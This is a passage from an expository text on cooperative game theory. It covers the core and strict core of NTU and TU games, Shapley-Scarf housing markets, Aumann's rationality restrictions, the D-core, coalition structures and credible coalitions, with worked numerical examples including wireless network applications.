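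In version B, lotteries over the plans are possible, and the payoffs of a feasible vector add up to at most 6. If all three players get at least 2, the vector must be (2, 2, 2). Suppose someone gets less than 2, say player 2. Then player 1 must get 3 to prevent {1,2} from blocking. Only the plan (3, 2, 1), chosen with certainty, gives player 1 that much, so player 3 gets at most 1. But then {2,3} blocks. The same reasoning, with the players' roles rotated, applies if player 1 or player 3 gets less than 2, so only (2, 2, 2) can be in the core. No pair blocks it, since each pair has a member who can get no more than 2 in that pair, and N cannot raise all three payoffs without exceeding a total of 6. The core is therefore {(2, 2, 2)}.

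With transfers, the core would be empty. If every pair could divide its 5 freely and the grand coalition could divide its 6, a core allocation would have to give each pair at least 5. Adding the three inequalities, as in the majority game, shows that the grand coalition would need at least 7.5.

Version C has a joint plan worth (2.5, 2.5, 2.5). The core excludes vectors at or below one of the original plans, for the reasons given for version A. In the remaining vectors, nobody gets more than 2.5. Since this is less than 3, the three conditions on pairs reduce to x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≥ 2 and x₃ ≥ 2. The grand coalition blocks if all three payoffs are below 2.5, so at least one must equal 2.5. The core therefore contains every vector with all coordinates between 2 and 2.5 and at least one equal to 2.5, such as (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), (2.5, 2.1, 2.3) and (2, 2, 2.5).

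In version D the additional plan is (3, 3, 1), and the other two plans still fail because of {3,1} and {1,2}. Any core vector must therefore lie at or below (3, 3, 1). This gives player 3 at most 1, and individual rationality requires at least 1, so player 3 gets exactly 1. To prevent {2,3} from blocking, player 2 must get 3. To prevent {3,1} from blocking, player 1 must get at least 2. The grand coalition can't block, since no plan gives player 2 more than 3. The core is therefore the segment of vectors (t, 3, 1) with t from 2 to 3.

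Player 3 gets only the reservation payoff everywhere in this core. Given their current payoffs, neither possible partner could gain by working with player 3, and player 3 cannot pay them to switch.

### The shape of the core

The core is closed because V(N) is closed and the payoffs that each coalition can block form an open set. It is also bounded, since the reservation payoffs bound it from below and the individually rational part of V(N) is bounded above. In Shapley's 1972 version, the feasible set can be larger than the set that determines what the grand coalition can block, so he guarantees a bounded core only when the two sets match or the feasible set is bounded.

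In a TU game the core is convex too. *The Core* derives this from the linear inequalities that define the core. If two payoff vectors each give a coalition S a total of at least v(S), so does any weighted average of them. Bludov and Musin give an example in which three players share a loss. Players 1, 2 and 3 would lose 10, 15 and 20 alone. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} would lose 22, 28 and 32, and all three players together lose 35. Bludov and Musin note that (−8, −12, −15) is in the core. The core is a hexagon around that point, with corners such as (−10, −7, −18) and (−3, −15, −17).

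The core of an NTU game need not be convex. In version C it consists of three squares that meet at (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), like three faces of a cube at one corner. Both (2.5, 2, 2) and (2, 2.5, 2) belong to the core, but their midpoint (2.25, 2.25, 2) does not, because the grand coalition can give everyone more.

The core can fail to be convex even when the payoff sets are convex. The two-player core that runs from (1, 4) through (2, 4) and (5, 2) to (5, 1) comes from a convex V(N), but the midpoint of its two ends, (3, 2.5), is not in the core because both players can do better.

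An NTU core can also consist of separate pieces. Suppose the grand coalition in version D can also carry out a plan worth (1, 3, 3). The segment (t, 3, 1) remains in the core, since player 2 still can't get more than 3. For payoffs at or below (1, 3, 3), player 1 gets at most 1, so player 3 must get 3 to prevent {3,1} from blocking, and player 2 must get at least 2 to prevent {1,2} from blocking. This adds the segment (1, s, 3) with s from 2 to 3. The two segments have no point in common, and moving from the first to the second would lower player 1's payoff by at least 1 and raise player 3's by 2.

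### The strict core

Blocking requires every member of the coalition to gain. A weaker requirement is that at least one member gains and no member loses. The strict core consists of the vectors in V(N) that no coalition can improve on in this weaker sense. It is a subset of the core, because a coalition that can make all its members better off also meets the weaker requirement. Some authors call the strict core the strong core and the ordinary core the weak core.

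| Version | Core | Strict core |
|---|---|---|
| A | Empty | Empty |
| B | (2, 2, 2) | Empty |
| C | All coordinates from 2 to 2.5, at least one equal to 2.5 | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
| D | (t, 3, 1) with t from 2 to 3 | Empty |

In version B, players 1 and 2 can leave (2, 2, 2) for their partnership, which raises player 1's payoff to 3 and leaves player 2 at 2. In version C, the grand coalition can move from any other core vector to (2.5, 2.5, 2.5), which raises at least one player's payoff and lowers nobody's. The vector (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) is in the strict core, because in every pair one member would fall to 2 and each of the original plans would leave someone worse off. In version D, player 2 gets 3 at every core vector and would also get 3 in a partnership with player 3. Player 3 would gain from that partnership, so the strict core is empty.

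*Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) proves that a strict core allocation in these markets is individually rational, strongly Pareto efficient and in the ordinary core. The converse is false. In version D, (3, 3, 1) has all three properties, but {2,3} can make player 3 better off without making player 2 worse off.

In TU games the two cores coincide, because a member who gains can give part of the gain to the others. They also coincide when every V(S) is non-level, by the argument that makes weak and strong efficiency coincide in V(N). Bhattacharya objects to this hidden transferability. The choice between the two cores therefore matters when a member who gains cannot share the gain.

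### The housing market

A well-known case is the market Shapley and Scarf described in 1974, in which each trader owns one indivisible good, such as a house, and has no use for more than one. Traders rank the houses and can exchange them, but there is no money. *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods* (Roth and Postlewaite, 1977) gives an example with three traders. Trader 1 likes house 3 best, then house 2, then their own. Trader 2 likes house 1 best. Trader 3 likes house 2 best, then their own, then house 1.

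A three-way exchange can give every trader their favourite house. Suppose instead that only traders 1 and 2 swap, and trader 3 keeps house 3. This allocation is still in the core. Trader 2 already has their favourite, so a blocking coalition could include only traders 1 and 3. They don't own house 2 at the outset, and a swap between them would leave trader 3 with house 1. The allocation is not in the strict core, because the three-way exchange would make traders 1 and 3 better off while trader 2 still got house 1.

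Roth and Postlewaite object that such an allocation is stable only until the traders carry it out. Once traders 1 and 2 have swapped, trader 1 owns house 2 and trader 3 owns house 3, and each prefers the other's house. They can now trade without trader 2's help, so the argument holds even if an indifferent member has no motive to join a coalition.

When no trader is indifferent between two houses, the strict core of the market contains exactly one allocation. The top trading cycles procedure, which Shapley and Scarf attribute to David Gale, finds it. Each trader points to the owner of their favourite house, who may be the trader themselves. Since there are finitely many traders, some of them must form a cycle. The traders in the cycle exchange houses and leave, and the rest repeat the procedure with the remaining houses.

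Any allocation in the strict core must match this outcome. The traders in the first cycle can get their favourite houses by trading among themselves, so if an allocation gave one of them anything else, they could make that trader better off without making the others in the cycle worse off. Once the first cycle's houses are fixed, the same argument applies to the second cycle, and so on.

No coalition can improve on the outcome either. In the earliest cycle that includes a coalition member, that member could gain only from a house that left in a still earlier cycle, whose owner is not in the coalition. Without ties, the member must then receive the same house as before, and so must everyone else in the cycle. Repeating the argument for later cycles shows that nobody in the coalition gains. Roth and Postlewaite also show that this is the only competitive allocation, meaning one that can arise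 when houses have prices and each trader buys the best house they can afford by selling their own.

When preferences include ties, the strict core can be empty. Suppose traders 1 and 3 want house 2 most and their own house next, while trader 2 likes houses 1 and 3 equally and prefers either to house 2. If traders 1 and 2 swap, traders 2 and 3 can improve on the result, because trader 3 gains and trader 2 loses nothing. If traders 2 and 3 swap, traders 1 and 2 can improve on the result in the same way. If nobody trades, trader 2 and either of the others can both gain by swapping. Any other exchange gives trader 1 or trader 3 a house they like less than their own. *The Strong Core of Housing Markets with Partial Order Preferences* (2025) credits Quint and Wako with an efficient algorithm that finds a strict core allocation or shows that none exists.

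The ordinary core of a housing market is never empty. *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences* (2025) gives a short argument for markets with ties, which starts by breaking the ties in any way and running top trading cycles. If a coalition could make all its members strictly better off than in the resulting allocation under their true preferences, it could also do so under the preferences with ties broken, since breaking ties leaves strict preferences unchanged. No such coalition exists, because top trading cycles always gives a core allocation when there are no ties.

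Roth and Postlewaite's objection therefore does not require giving up the ordinary core. They prove that every housing market has at least one core allocation that remains in the core after the traders have carried it out and can trade their new houses. In the example with ties, the swap between traders 1 and 2 is such an allocation. Both traders then have a house they like at least as much as any other, so trader 3 cannot offer either of them a strict gain. The strict core is empty here only because trader 2 might switch partners for no gain.

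The problem disappears when goods are divisible, preferences are continuous and traders always want more. Roth and Postlewaite argue that if an exchange helped some traders and left others indifferent, those who gained could give the others a tiny amount of a divisible good, and then everyone would gain. V(S) should include the results of such gifts, because the coalition can make them. When such gifts are impossible, the strict core assumes that an indifferent player will still cooperate, while the ordinary core assumes that players cooperate only if they gain.

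## Does the core change if only rational payoff vectors count as outcomes?

The usual definition of blocking does not restrict what the outsiders would get. Bhattacharya, for example, requires only that the coalition's own part of the alternative belong to V(S). Aumann's 1961 definition is stricter. It fixes a set R of payoff vectors that count as outcomes, and a coalition can object to one outcome only by naming another. The R-core is the set of members of R that no other member of R dominates, so the whole dominating vector, including the outsiders' payoffs, must belong to R.

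A smaller R contains fewer candidates for the core, but also fewer vectors that could dominate them. Removing a dominated vector from R can therefore change the core, as in Version A of the three-partner game. If R consists of the three plans, the R-core is empty, because the plans dominate one another in a cycle. If (1, 3, 2) is removed from R, players 2 and 3 can no longer leave (3, 2, 1) for it, and no other plan dominates (3, 2, 1). Since (3, 2, 1) still dominates (2, 1, 3), the R-core is now {(3, 2, 1)}.

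This is a reason to be careful with a restriction that looks harmless, namely to admit only outcomes that rational players might accept. Aumann writes H for the set of payoff vectors that all the players can bring about by a joint strategy, which may involve lotteries. He considers four choices of R:

- all of H
- the group rational vectors in H
- the individually rational vectors in H
- the vectors in H that are both, which are the imputations

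In the three-partner game, the choice of outcomes makes no difference to the core, even if H is replaced by all of V(N). If {1,2} blocks a vector, the plan (3, 2, 1) dominates it, and this plan is an imputation in all four versions. The other two plans dominate the vectors that the other two pairs block. If a player gets less than 1, the plan that gives that player exactly 1 dominates the vector. If all three players could gain, the vector is not group rational, so either R excludes it or R also contains a vector that is better for everyone.

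### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proves in Theorem 8 that all four choices of R give the same core in any "ordinary" game, meaning one where V(N) consists of H and everything below it. His definition of a game already requires superadditivity, convex sets V(S), and an H that is a compact convex polyhedron (a bounded solid with flat faces). The requirement on H is mild. Every game with finitely many strategies meets it, because H then consists of the weighted averages of finitely many payoff vectors. The theorem does not cover versions A, C and D of the three-partner game, because their sets V(N) are not convex, but the four choices still give the same core in those versions.

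The two rationality conditions need different arguments. Individual rationality depends on superadditivity, and group rationality on the flat faces.

Restricting outcomes to individually rational payoff vectors removes no member of the core, because every vector in the H-core is already individually rational. Superadditivity puts b, the vector of reservation payoffs, in V(N), so H contains some y that gives everyone at least their reservation payoff. If a vector x in H gives player i less than b_i, then a point a short way along the line from x to y gives player i more than x does, but no more than b_i. This point belongs to H because H is convex, so it dominates x via {i}, and x is not in the H-core.

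Restricting outcomes to individually rational vectors may remove a vector that dominates an individually rational vector x, but some individually rational vector still dominates x. Suppose y dominates x via S but gives some outsiders less than they could get alone. Consider the combination that gives the members of S their payoffs in y and each outsider i the reservation payoff b_i. S can secure its part and each outsider can secure b_i, so by superadditivity N can achieve the combination, and H contains a vector w that is at least as good for everyone. This w is individually rational, but it may give S more than S can secure. We therefore again go only a short way from x towards w, to a point where the members of S get more than in x but less than in y. Everyone still gets at least the reservation payoff there, so this point is individually rational and dominates x.

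This argument uses superadditivity only to merge S with outsiders who are on their own, and it does not require flat faces. It also shows that Aumann's definition and the usual one agree on H, because if S blocks a vector in H, the same construction turns the coalition's alternative into a complete vector in H that dominates the blocked one. The usual core can contain further vectors only below H, where players throw payoff away. If players 1 and 2 from the three-partner game can bring about only (3, 2) together, Aumann's core is that single point, while the usual core also contains (3, 1.5).

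### How far up is the frontier?

Restricting R to group rational vectors cannot remove a member of the core either, because the grand coalition dominates every vector in H that is not group rational. But the restriction could again add members by excluding vectors that dominate others. Suppose x is group rational and z dominates it via S, but z lies below the frontier. Raising everyone's payoff from z to reach the frontier also raises the payoffs of S, perhaps beyond what S can secure.

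The solution is to move back from z to a point close to x on the line between them before raising payoffs to the frontier. This point gives the members of S only slightly more than x does, so their payoffs can rise before they reach those in z. Whether there is enough room depends on how much payoffs must rise to reach the frontier.

A polyhedron has finitely many faces, and a direction that raises all payoffs from one point inside a face also works, for some distance, from every other point inside it, so finitely many directions are enough. Aumann deduces that there is a number K such that from any point below the frontier, the players can reach the frontier by a move in which the largest increase in a player's payoff is at most K times the smallest.

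Suppose the climb starts from a point where each payoff is within δ of its value in x. If the climb raised some player's payoff by more than Kδ, it would raise everyone's by more than δ, and everyone would end up with more than in x, which is impossible because x is group rational. So no payoff rises by more than Kδ or ends up more than (K + 1)δ above its value in x. If δ is small enough that (K + 1)δ is below the smallest gain from x to z for any member of S, the climb ends at a group rational vector that S prefers to x and whose S-part S can secure. Aumann's own proof is longer and uses a second point on the frontier, but it relies on the same bound. For the imputations, he applies the result to the individually rational part of H, which is also a polyhedron.

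On a curved set, such as the circle Aumann mentions, there may be no such K. Suppose two players' feasible set is the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), so that the frontier is the quarter-circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0). To reach the frontier from (−0.1, 0.995), player 1 must gain at least 0.1, while player 2 can gain at most about 0.005, a ratio of at least about 20 to 1. From (−0.01, 0.99995) the ratio is at least about 200 to 1, and it grows without limit as the starting point approaches (0, 1) along the circle.

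### A curved set that enlarges the core

With three players, the curvature can change the core. Aumann builds a solid H with a floor, where player 3 gets 0, and a roof, where player 3 gets 1. Players 1 and 2 never get less than 0. Their payoffs satisfy

x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 on the floor, and x₁² + (x₂ + 1)² ≤ 4 on the roof.

H consists of the floor, the roof and all weighted averages of their points, and V(N) is H and everything below it. Each player can get 0 alone, and any pair can secure up to 1/2 for each of its members. The game lacks only the flat faces. It is superadditive because H contains (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which is at least as good as anything a pair and a single player can achieve separately. This vector is in H because it is halfway between (1/2, 1/2, 0) on the floor and (1/2, 1/2, 1) on the roof.

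The floor's and roof's curves both pass through (0, 1), but the roof's curve is higher for every larger x₁. At x₁ = 0.5, for example, player 2 can get about 0.87 on the floor and 0.94 on the roof. The limit for players 1 and 2 therefore moves outward as player 3's payoff rises, except at (0, 1). If x₃ is below 1, all three players can gain unless players 1 and 2 are at (0, 1). On the roof, player 3 already has the maximum, so the three cannot all gain. The group rational vectors are thus the whole roof and the vertical edge from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1).

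The vector (0, 1, 0), at the bottom of the edge, is group rational because player 2 can never get more than 1. But (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) dominates it via {1,3}, because both members rise from 0 to 1/2, which is exactly what the pair can secure. So (0, 1, 0) is not in the core relative to H.

However, no group rational vector dominates (0, 1, 0). Player 2 cannot gain and so cannot belong to the objecting coalition. Players 1 and 3 can each get only 0 alone, which they already have. The pair {1,3} would need a vector with x₁ and x₃ both above 0 and at most 1/2. Every vector on the roof has x₃ = 1, which is more than the pair can secure, and every vector on the edge has x₁ = 0, so player 1 gains nothing. So (0, 1, 0) belongs to the core relative to the group rational vectors. The same is true of every (0, 1, t) with t below 1/2, so the restricted core gains the lower half of the edge.

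Moving from (0, 1, 0) toward (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) doesn't help here. The points in between have the form (s, 1 − s, s). However small s is, raising everyone's payoff to the frontier leads to the roof, because that is the only part of the frontier where player 1's payoff is positive. Player 3's payoff then jumps from s to 1.

The problem disappears if the two curves are straightened, so that the limits are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 on the floor and x₁/2 + x₂ ≤ 1 on the roof, with everything else unchanged. The midpoint of (0, 1, 0) and the roof point (1, 1/2, 1) is (1/2, 3/4, 1/2). This point is group rational because x₁/2 + x₂ equals 1 there and is at most 1 throughout the solid. It gives players 1 and 3 exactly 1/2 each, so it dominates (0, 1, 0) via {1,3}.

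Since every vector in Aumann's H is individually rational, restricting outcomes to imputations enlarges the core in the same way. Admitting only individually rational vectors would leave the core unchanged even on other curved sets, because that half of the proof does not use the flat faces. Aumann notes that games with infinitely many strategies can produce such sets. The usual definition avoids the problem because {1,3} can block (0, 1, 0) by securing 1/2 for each member, whether or not some payoff to player 2 would make the full vector group rational.

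### Two cores for TU games

In a TU game, group rationality causes no such trouble. If a coalition smaller than N objects with a vector that leaves part of v(N) unused, the unused part can go to the outsiders, which puts the vector on the frontier without changing the coalition's payoffs. Individual rationality still matters, though, and the literature has two definitions of the core. *The set of undominated imputations and the core*, by Llerena and Rafels, traces both to Gillies. One is the familiar core, defined by an inequality for each coalition. The other, the D-core, consists of the imputations that no other imputation dominates.

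The D-core always contains the core, and the two coincide in every superadditive game. A weaker condition is enough, as Tijs, Brânzei and colleagues (2002), in *On Cores and Stable Sets for Fuzzy Games*, recall:

v(N) ≥ v(S) + the sum of v({i}) over the players i outside S, for every coalition S.

If an imputation gives S less than v(S), we can raise the payoffs of its members by equal amounts until they add up to v(S), and divide the rest of v(N) among the outsiders. The condition guarantees that enough remains to give each outsider i at least v({i}), so the result is an imputation that dominates the first one. As in Aumann's proof, we only need S to be able to merge with outsiders who are on their own.

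Without the condition, the two definitions can differ. Llerena and Rafels give an example from earlier work by Rafels and Tijs. Alone, players 1 and 2 can each get 0 and player 3 can get 1. The pair {1,2} can get 2, each of the other pairs can get 1, and all three players together can get 2. The core is empty because {1,2} would need 2 and player 3 would need 1, which is more than the 2 available. But the D-core is the segment from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1).

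At the point (1/2, 1/2, 1) on that segment, players 1 and 2 could double their payoffs by leaving. To express this as domination, they need a vector such as (1, 1, 0), which adds up to 2 but is not an imputation because it gives player 3 less than 1. The vector (1, 1, 1) would give player 3 enough, but the grand coalition cannot achieve it.

When a game has imputations, its D-core is the core of a second game, in which the value of each coalition S is capped at what is left of v(N) after every outsider i has received v({i}). In the example, this lowers the value of {1,2} from 2 to 1. Kikuta's *A property of the undominated core for TU games* gives two more examples. In both, single players have value 0, {1,2} has 2, {1,3} has 3 and N has 5. If {2,3} has 5, the core is {(0, 2, 3)}. If {2,3} has 6, the core is empty, but the D-core is still {(0, 2, 3)}, because no imputation can give players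 2 and 3 more than 5 together.

The core and the D-core are equal whenever the core is non-empty, as Tijs and colleagues note. A core vector gives S at least v(S) and each outsider i at least v({i}), and the payoffs add up to v(N), so the condition above holds for every S. Therefore, if the two sets differ, the core is empty and the D-core is not. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Core in the theory of games* states without conditions that the undominated imputations are those that satisfy the inequalities, which is true for superadditive games but not for these examples. *On the Cores of Cooperative Games and the Stability of the Weber Set* (Tijs and Rafels, 1998) gives explicit conditions for the two sets to be equal.

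Where the core and the D-core differ, the core's inequalities are the better test of stability, because a coalition can leave even if the grand coalition could not reproduce the result. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* gives an example in which players 1, 2 and 3 get 1, 1 and 2 alone, {1,2} gets 3, the other pairs get 0, and N gets 4. The only imputation is (1, 1, 2). It is in the D-core because no other imputation exists to dominate it, although players 1 and 2 could get 3 between them instead of 2. The 2014 paper then adds payoff constraints that limit {1,2} to a total of 2. The only imputation is still (1, 1, 2), but it is now in the core because the pair has no better alternative.

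## Why the grand coalition is singled out

In the example from Rafels and Tijs, players 1 and 2 can get 2 as a pair and player 3 can get 1 alone, but all three together can get only 2. The players would do better to split up, yet the definition of the core takes its candidates only from V(N), the outcomes that all the players can reach together. This restriction needs a special assumption. N can also block outcomes, but that needs no such assumption, since N is as free to improve on an outcome as any other coalition.

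### What superadditivity contributes

Suppose the players split into several coalitions, and each coalition secures some payoffs for its own members. If the game is superadditive, the coalitions can merge one after another without anyone losing, so V(N) contains the combined payoff vector. Since this holds for every partition, a theorist can find all the feasible outcomes by looking only at V(N).

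To single out the grand coalition N, it is enough that N can achieve whatever the coalitions in any partition of the players can achieve. *Coalitions in Cooperative Wireless Networks* (Mathur, Sankar and Mandayam, 2008) calls such games cohesive. A cohesive game need not be superadditive. For example, players 1 and 2 might do worse as a pair than alone but work well in a group of three.

The weaker condition is enough because the payoff sets of smaller coalitions matter only for blocking. If a coalition S could make all its members better off by splitting into parts, each part could block on its own. So adding the outcomes of such splits to V(S) does not change the core unless S is N.

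### When the players do better apart

The lecture notes *Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)* contain another game in which players only rank coalitions. Players 1 and 2 like being a pair best, then being alone, then being in a group of three, and then being in a pair with player 3. Player 3 likes the group of three best and being alone least. If all three form one group, players 1 and 2 will leave it, so no outcome in V(N) is stable. But if players 1 and 2 form a pair and player 3 stays alone, no coalition can object, because players 1 and 2 have their favourite coalition and player 3 cannot improve without one of them. The usual definition of the core excludes this stable outcome because N cannot produce it.

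Even a non-empty core can leave out good outcomes. Zhao (2006), in *The Maximal Payoff and Coalition Formation in Coalitional Games*, gives an example similar to the three-partner game. Each player can get 1 alone, {1,2} can get (3, 2), {1,3} can get (2, 2), {2,3} can get (2, 3), and all three together can divide a total of 5. Player 2 must get at least 2, because otherwise players 1 and 3 would each need at least 3 to keep {1,2} and {2,3} from blocking, which exceeds the total. Player 1 or player 3 must also get at least 2, or {1,3} would block, and the remaining player needs at least 1. These minimums add up to 5, so the core contains only (2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2).

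No partition can make every player better off than at a core vector, because each coalition in the partition would then block that vector. A partition can still help some players without harming the rest. At (2, 2, 1), for example, the pair {1,2} does not block because player 2 would gain nothing. If the pair left anyway, the payoffs would be (3, 2, 1), which is better for player 1 and no worse for the others.

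### Letting outcomes arise from any partition

Aumann and Dreze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, drop the assumption that the grand coalition N forms. They study TU games with a coalition structure, which is a partition of the players into coalitions B₁, …, B_p. The members of each B_k divide exactly v(B_k) among themselves. The core for this structure is the set of payoff vectors that divide the values this way and give every coalition S at least v(S). In the example from Rafels and Tijs, the usual core is empty, but the core for the structure {1,2}, {3} is the segment from (2, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 1).

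S may be any coalition, including one that cuts across the partition. Aumann and Dreze use a voting game in which players 1, 2 and 3 have one vote each, player 4 has two, and any coalition with at least three votes wins 1. Suppose the structure is {1}, {2,3,4}. Considered as a separate game, {2,3,4} has the core vector (0, 0, 1), because players 2 and 3 cannot win without player 4. But player 1 gets nothing in this structure, so players 1, 2 and 3 together get 0 and could win 1 by forming a coalition. To prevent this, players 2 and 3 would have to receive the full 1 between them, but then {1,4} would block, so the core for the structure is empty.

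Aumann and Dreze also show that the core for a structure, when it is non-empty, equals the core of the game's superadditive cover. The cover replaces v(S) by the most that S could get by dividing itself into any number of parts:

v̂(S) = the largest value of v(S₁) + … + v(S_m) over all partitions S₁, …, S_m of S.

Suppose x is in the core for the structure B₁, …, B_p. Then x gives every coalition at least its value under v, so however a coalition S is divided, x gives S at least the sum of its parts' values, and therefore at least v̂(S). The payoffs in x add up to v(B₁) + … + v(B_p), which cannot exceed v̂(N), so they add up to exactly v̂(N), and x is in the core of the cover. Conversely, any vector in the core of the cover has the same sum and gives each B_k at least v(B_k), so it must give each B_k exactly v(B_k) and is in the core for the structure. Any two structures with non-empty cores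 therefore have the same core.

For an NTU game, the corresponding remedy is to add to V(N) every payoff vector that some partition can produce. Zhao credits this use of partitions to earlier work, including Guesnerie and Oddou's c-core of 1979. The enlargement never removes a vector from the core, because if N could now block that vector using a partition, the coalitions in that partition could already have blocked it. In Zhao's example, the enlarged core consists of two segments, the vectors (t, 2, 1) and the vectors (1, 2, t), where t ranges from 2 to 3.

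The first segment comes from the structure {1,2}, {3} and the second from {2,3}, {1}. These structures have different cores, which cannot happen in a TU game, where only partitions with the largest total worth can be stable and they all support the same payoffs. Without transfers, player 1 prefers the first structure and player 3 prefers the second, and neither can pay the other to agree.

Zhao goes further and lets players divide their effort among overlapping coalitions. In one of his examples, three students each have 100 minutes of connection time to host online forums. A forum earns $1,000 whether two or all three students spend all their time on it. If each pair instead runs a forum for 50 minutes, the three forums earn $1,500 in total. In the NTU example above, the same kind of arrangement makes (2, 2, 2) feasible and joins the two segments of the enlarged core into one curve.

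Zhao proves that a core enlarged in this way is never empty, but the result depends on what limits the players. The students can log on to two computers at once, so only their total connection time matters. Three workers who can be with only one partner at a time cannot fit the same plan into a day, because the three pairs must take turns, and three half-days add up to a day and a half.

### How coalitions form and what forming them costs

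Players would not abandon a core vector for N once they had it, but they might never reach it, because negotiation may be costly. Suppose the players in version C start alone with 1 each, and that setting up the joint plan worth (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) costs each of them 2. Nobody would set it up, since each would be left with 0.5. But if they had already set it up, no coalition would leave. A continuing cost is easier to handle because the theorist can subtract it from the payoffs in V(S), though the game may then stop being superadditive.

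Saad and colleagues add two classes to canonical games to deal with such questions. In a coalition formation game, cooperation has drawbacks as well as gains, and the grand coalition N is seldom the best arrangement. The theorist asks which partition will form and how it changes when players move, arrive or leave. Checking every partition quickly becomes impractical, since even ten players can be partitioned in 115,975 ways.

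Saad and colleagues therefore describe procedures in which players make local changes. In one of them, coalitions merge, or a coalition splits, whenever this helps at least one of the players involved and harms none. In version A of the three-partner game, starting from three single players, 1 and 2 can merge and get payoffs of 3 and 2, leaving player 3 with 1. The process then stops, because any further merger or split would harm someone. Players 2 and 3 would both gain by forming a pair, but the rules prevent this because player 2 would first have to leave player 1 and drop to a payoff of 1. The process therefore ends in a partition even though the core is empty, and which partition it reaches depends on which pair merges first.

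One NTU example concerns unlicensed users of a radio band, who must stay silent while the licensed user transmits. Pooling their observations makes them less likely to miss a transmission but more likely to raise a false alarm. Each user's payoff reflects these two probabilities, which users cannot transfer to one another. When the probability of a false alarm is limited to 0.1, the users form many small coalitions, and the grand coalition N seldom forms. In a network of 30 users, cooperation reduces the average user's probability of missing a transmission by up to 86.6%.

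In a coalitional graph game, what a coalition can achieve also depends on which players are linked. In Myerson's original version, if players 2 and 3 have a link and player 1 has none, {1,2,3} can get only v({2,3}) + v({1}). Later versions let the payoff depend on the pattern of links even when all the members are connected. Saad and colleagues apply this to relay stations that pass data to a base station. Each station chooses where to send its data and may refuse links that others propose, so the solution is a network rather than just a partition.

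### A wireless network as a test case

The tutorial also reports work by Mathur and colleagues on when N is stable in a wireless network. The players are links, each a transmitter and its receiver, that share a channel and interfere with one another. In one of their models, the receivers in a coalition jointly use a linear detector to separate the members' signals. A link's payoff is its data rate, which rises with the strength of its signal relative to noise and interference. The detector gives each member a specific rate, and members cannot transfer any of their rate to one another. V(S) therefore has a single best vector, as in the three-partner game.

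The result depends on the detector. With one type, called MMSE, which reduces noise and interference together, every link gets its highest rate in N, so no coalition can block. A decorrelating detector removes all interference between members but amplifies the noise. For a coalition with s members, the ratio of link k's signal to noise and interference is

(received power of k) / (a·σ² + c²·(total received power of the links outside S)),

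where σ² is the noise power, ρ measures the overlap between any two signals, and

a = (1 + ρ(s − 2)) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + ρ(s − 1))) and c = ρ / (1 + ρ(s − 1)).

A larger coalition faces interference from fewer outside links, but the factor a increases with its size. Mathur and colleagues prove that the grand coalition N is stable when the noise is low enough relative to the signals.

A small case shows what happens at higher noise levels. Take three links, each with received power 1, and let ρ = 1/2. The denominators are then:

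| Coalition | Noise and interference for each member |
|---|---|
| One link | σ² + 1/2 |
| Two links | (4/3)σ² + 1/9 |
| All three links | (3/2)σ² |

The smallest denominator gives the highest rate. N is stable if σ² is at most 2/3. Between 2/3 and 7/6 the links do best in pairs, and above 7/6 they do best alone. At σ² = 1, for example, each member of a pair has a ratio of about 0.69, while a link in N or alone has about 0.67, so any pair blocks the outcome of N. The partition {1,2}, {3} is stable because link 3 could gain only by pairing with link 1 or 2, and neither would gain from switching. The game is superadditive only when the noise is low enough, although Saad and colleagues list it as canonical in their summary.

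Mathur and colleagues also study transmitters that decode and forward one another's messages. V(S) is then a region of possible rates. In their example, transmitters 1 and 2 have a strong connection, while transmitter 3 is farther away and has less power. If all three cooperate, transmitter 3 must decode the messages of the other two, and its poor reception limits their rates. The core is empty because, for every vector in V(N), the coalition {1,2} can give both its members a higher rate, even if transmitter 3 jams their signals as strongly as it can.

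### Would a blocking coalition hold together?

A blocking coalition might itself fall apart before its members receive what they expected, and it would then be odd to let its threat rule out an outcome. Ray (1989), in *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, therefore defines which coalitions are credible, starting with the smallest. Every one-player coalition is credible. A larger coalition S is credible if V(S) contains a vector that no smaller credible coalition within S blocks. Ray's modified core consists of the outcomes that no credible coalition blocks.

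Ray proves that the modified core equals the core, even though fewer coalitions can block. Suppose S blocks an outcome h by offering its members s, but S is not credible. Then some credible coalition T within S blocks s with a vector t. Every member of T gets more in t than in s, and more in s than in h. So T can block h directly, and h is excluded even if we don't count the threat from S.

Suppose, for example, that a fourth player joins the three-partner game and all four can achieve (1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 10). Let {1,2,3} have the plans of version A and a joint plan that gives each member 1.5. This coalition can block the four-player outcome with the joint plan, but the coalition isn't credible, because for each of its plans there is a pair that can block it. The pair {1,2} would leave the joint plan for (3, 2). The same pair can also leave the four-player outcome for (3, 2), so that outcome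 is unstable even without the block by {1,2,3}.

The result covers NTU games, since Ray lets V(S) be any non-empty set of payoff vectors and treats TU games as a special case. The proof only compares different payoffs to the same player, so it doesn't need convexity, superadditivity or transfers. The proof also works for the strict core.

A credible coalition could still make an offer that would not last. In his *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray therefore requires a coalition's proposed payoff vector to pass the same test, and again obtains the ordinary core. This result depends on letting coalitions divide their payoffs as they like. Suppose one player owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a pair of gloves is worth 1. In the core, the owner of the left glove gets everything. If every coalition must share as equally as the threats of its subcoalitions allow, a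 pair can offer only 1/2 to each member. When all three players cooperate, the owner of the left glove then gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each.

Ray's theorem also considers only departures by members of the blocking coalition. In the cycle of version A, the pair {2,3} that blocks (3, 2, 1) is credible, since neither member can do better alone. But if player 3 then leaves to join player 1, player 2 ends up with 1 instead of the original 2. Had player 2 foreseen this, they might have stayed with player 1. However, players 1 and 2 could also reunite later. To determine which of these chains of moves a player should take into account, Ray turns to explicit models of bargaining.

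### Outsiders who respond

Using the sets V(S) also means assuming that a coalition's payoffs do not depend on how the outsiders organize themselves. This holds for the cooperating receivers, because the transmitters send the same signals whichever receivers work together, but not for cooperating transmitters, whose signals change with the coalitions they join.

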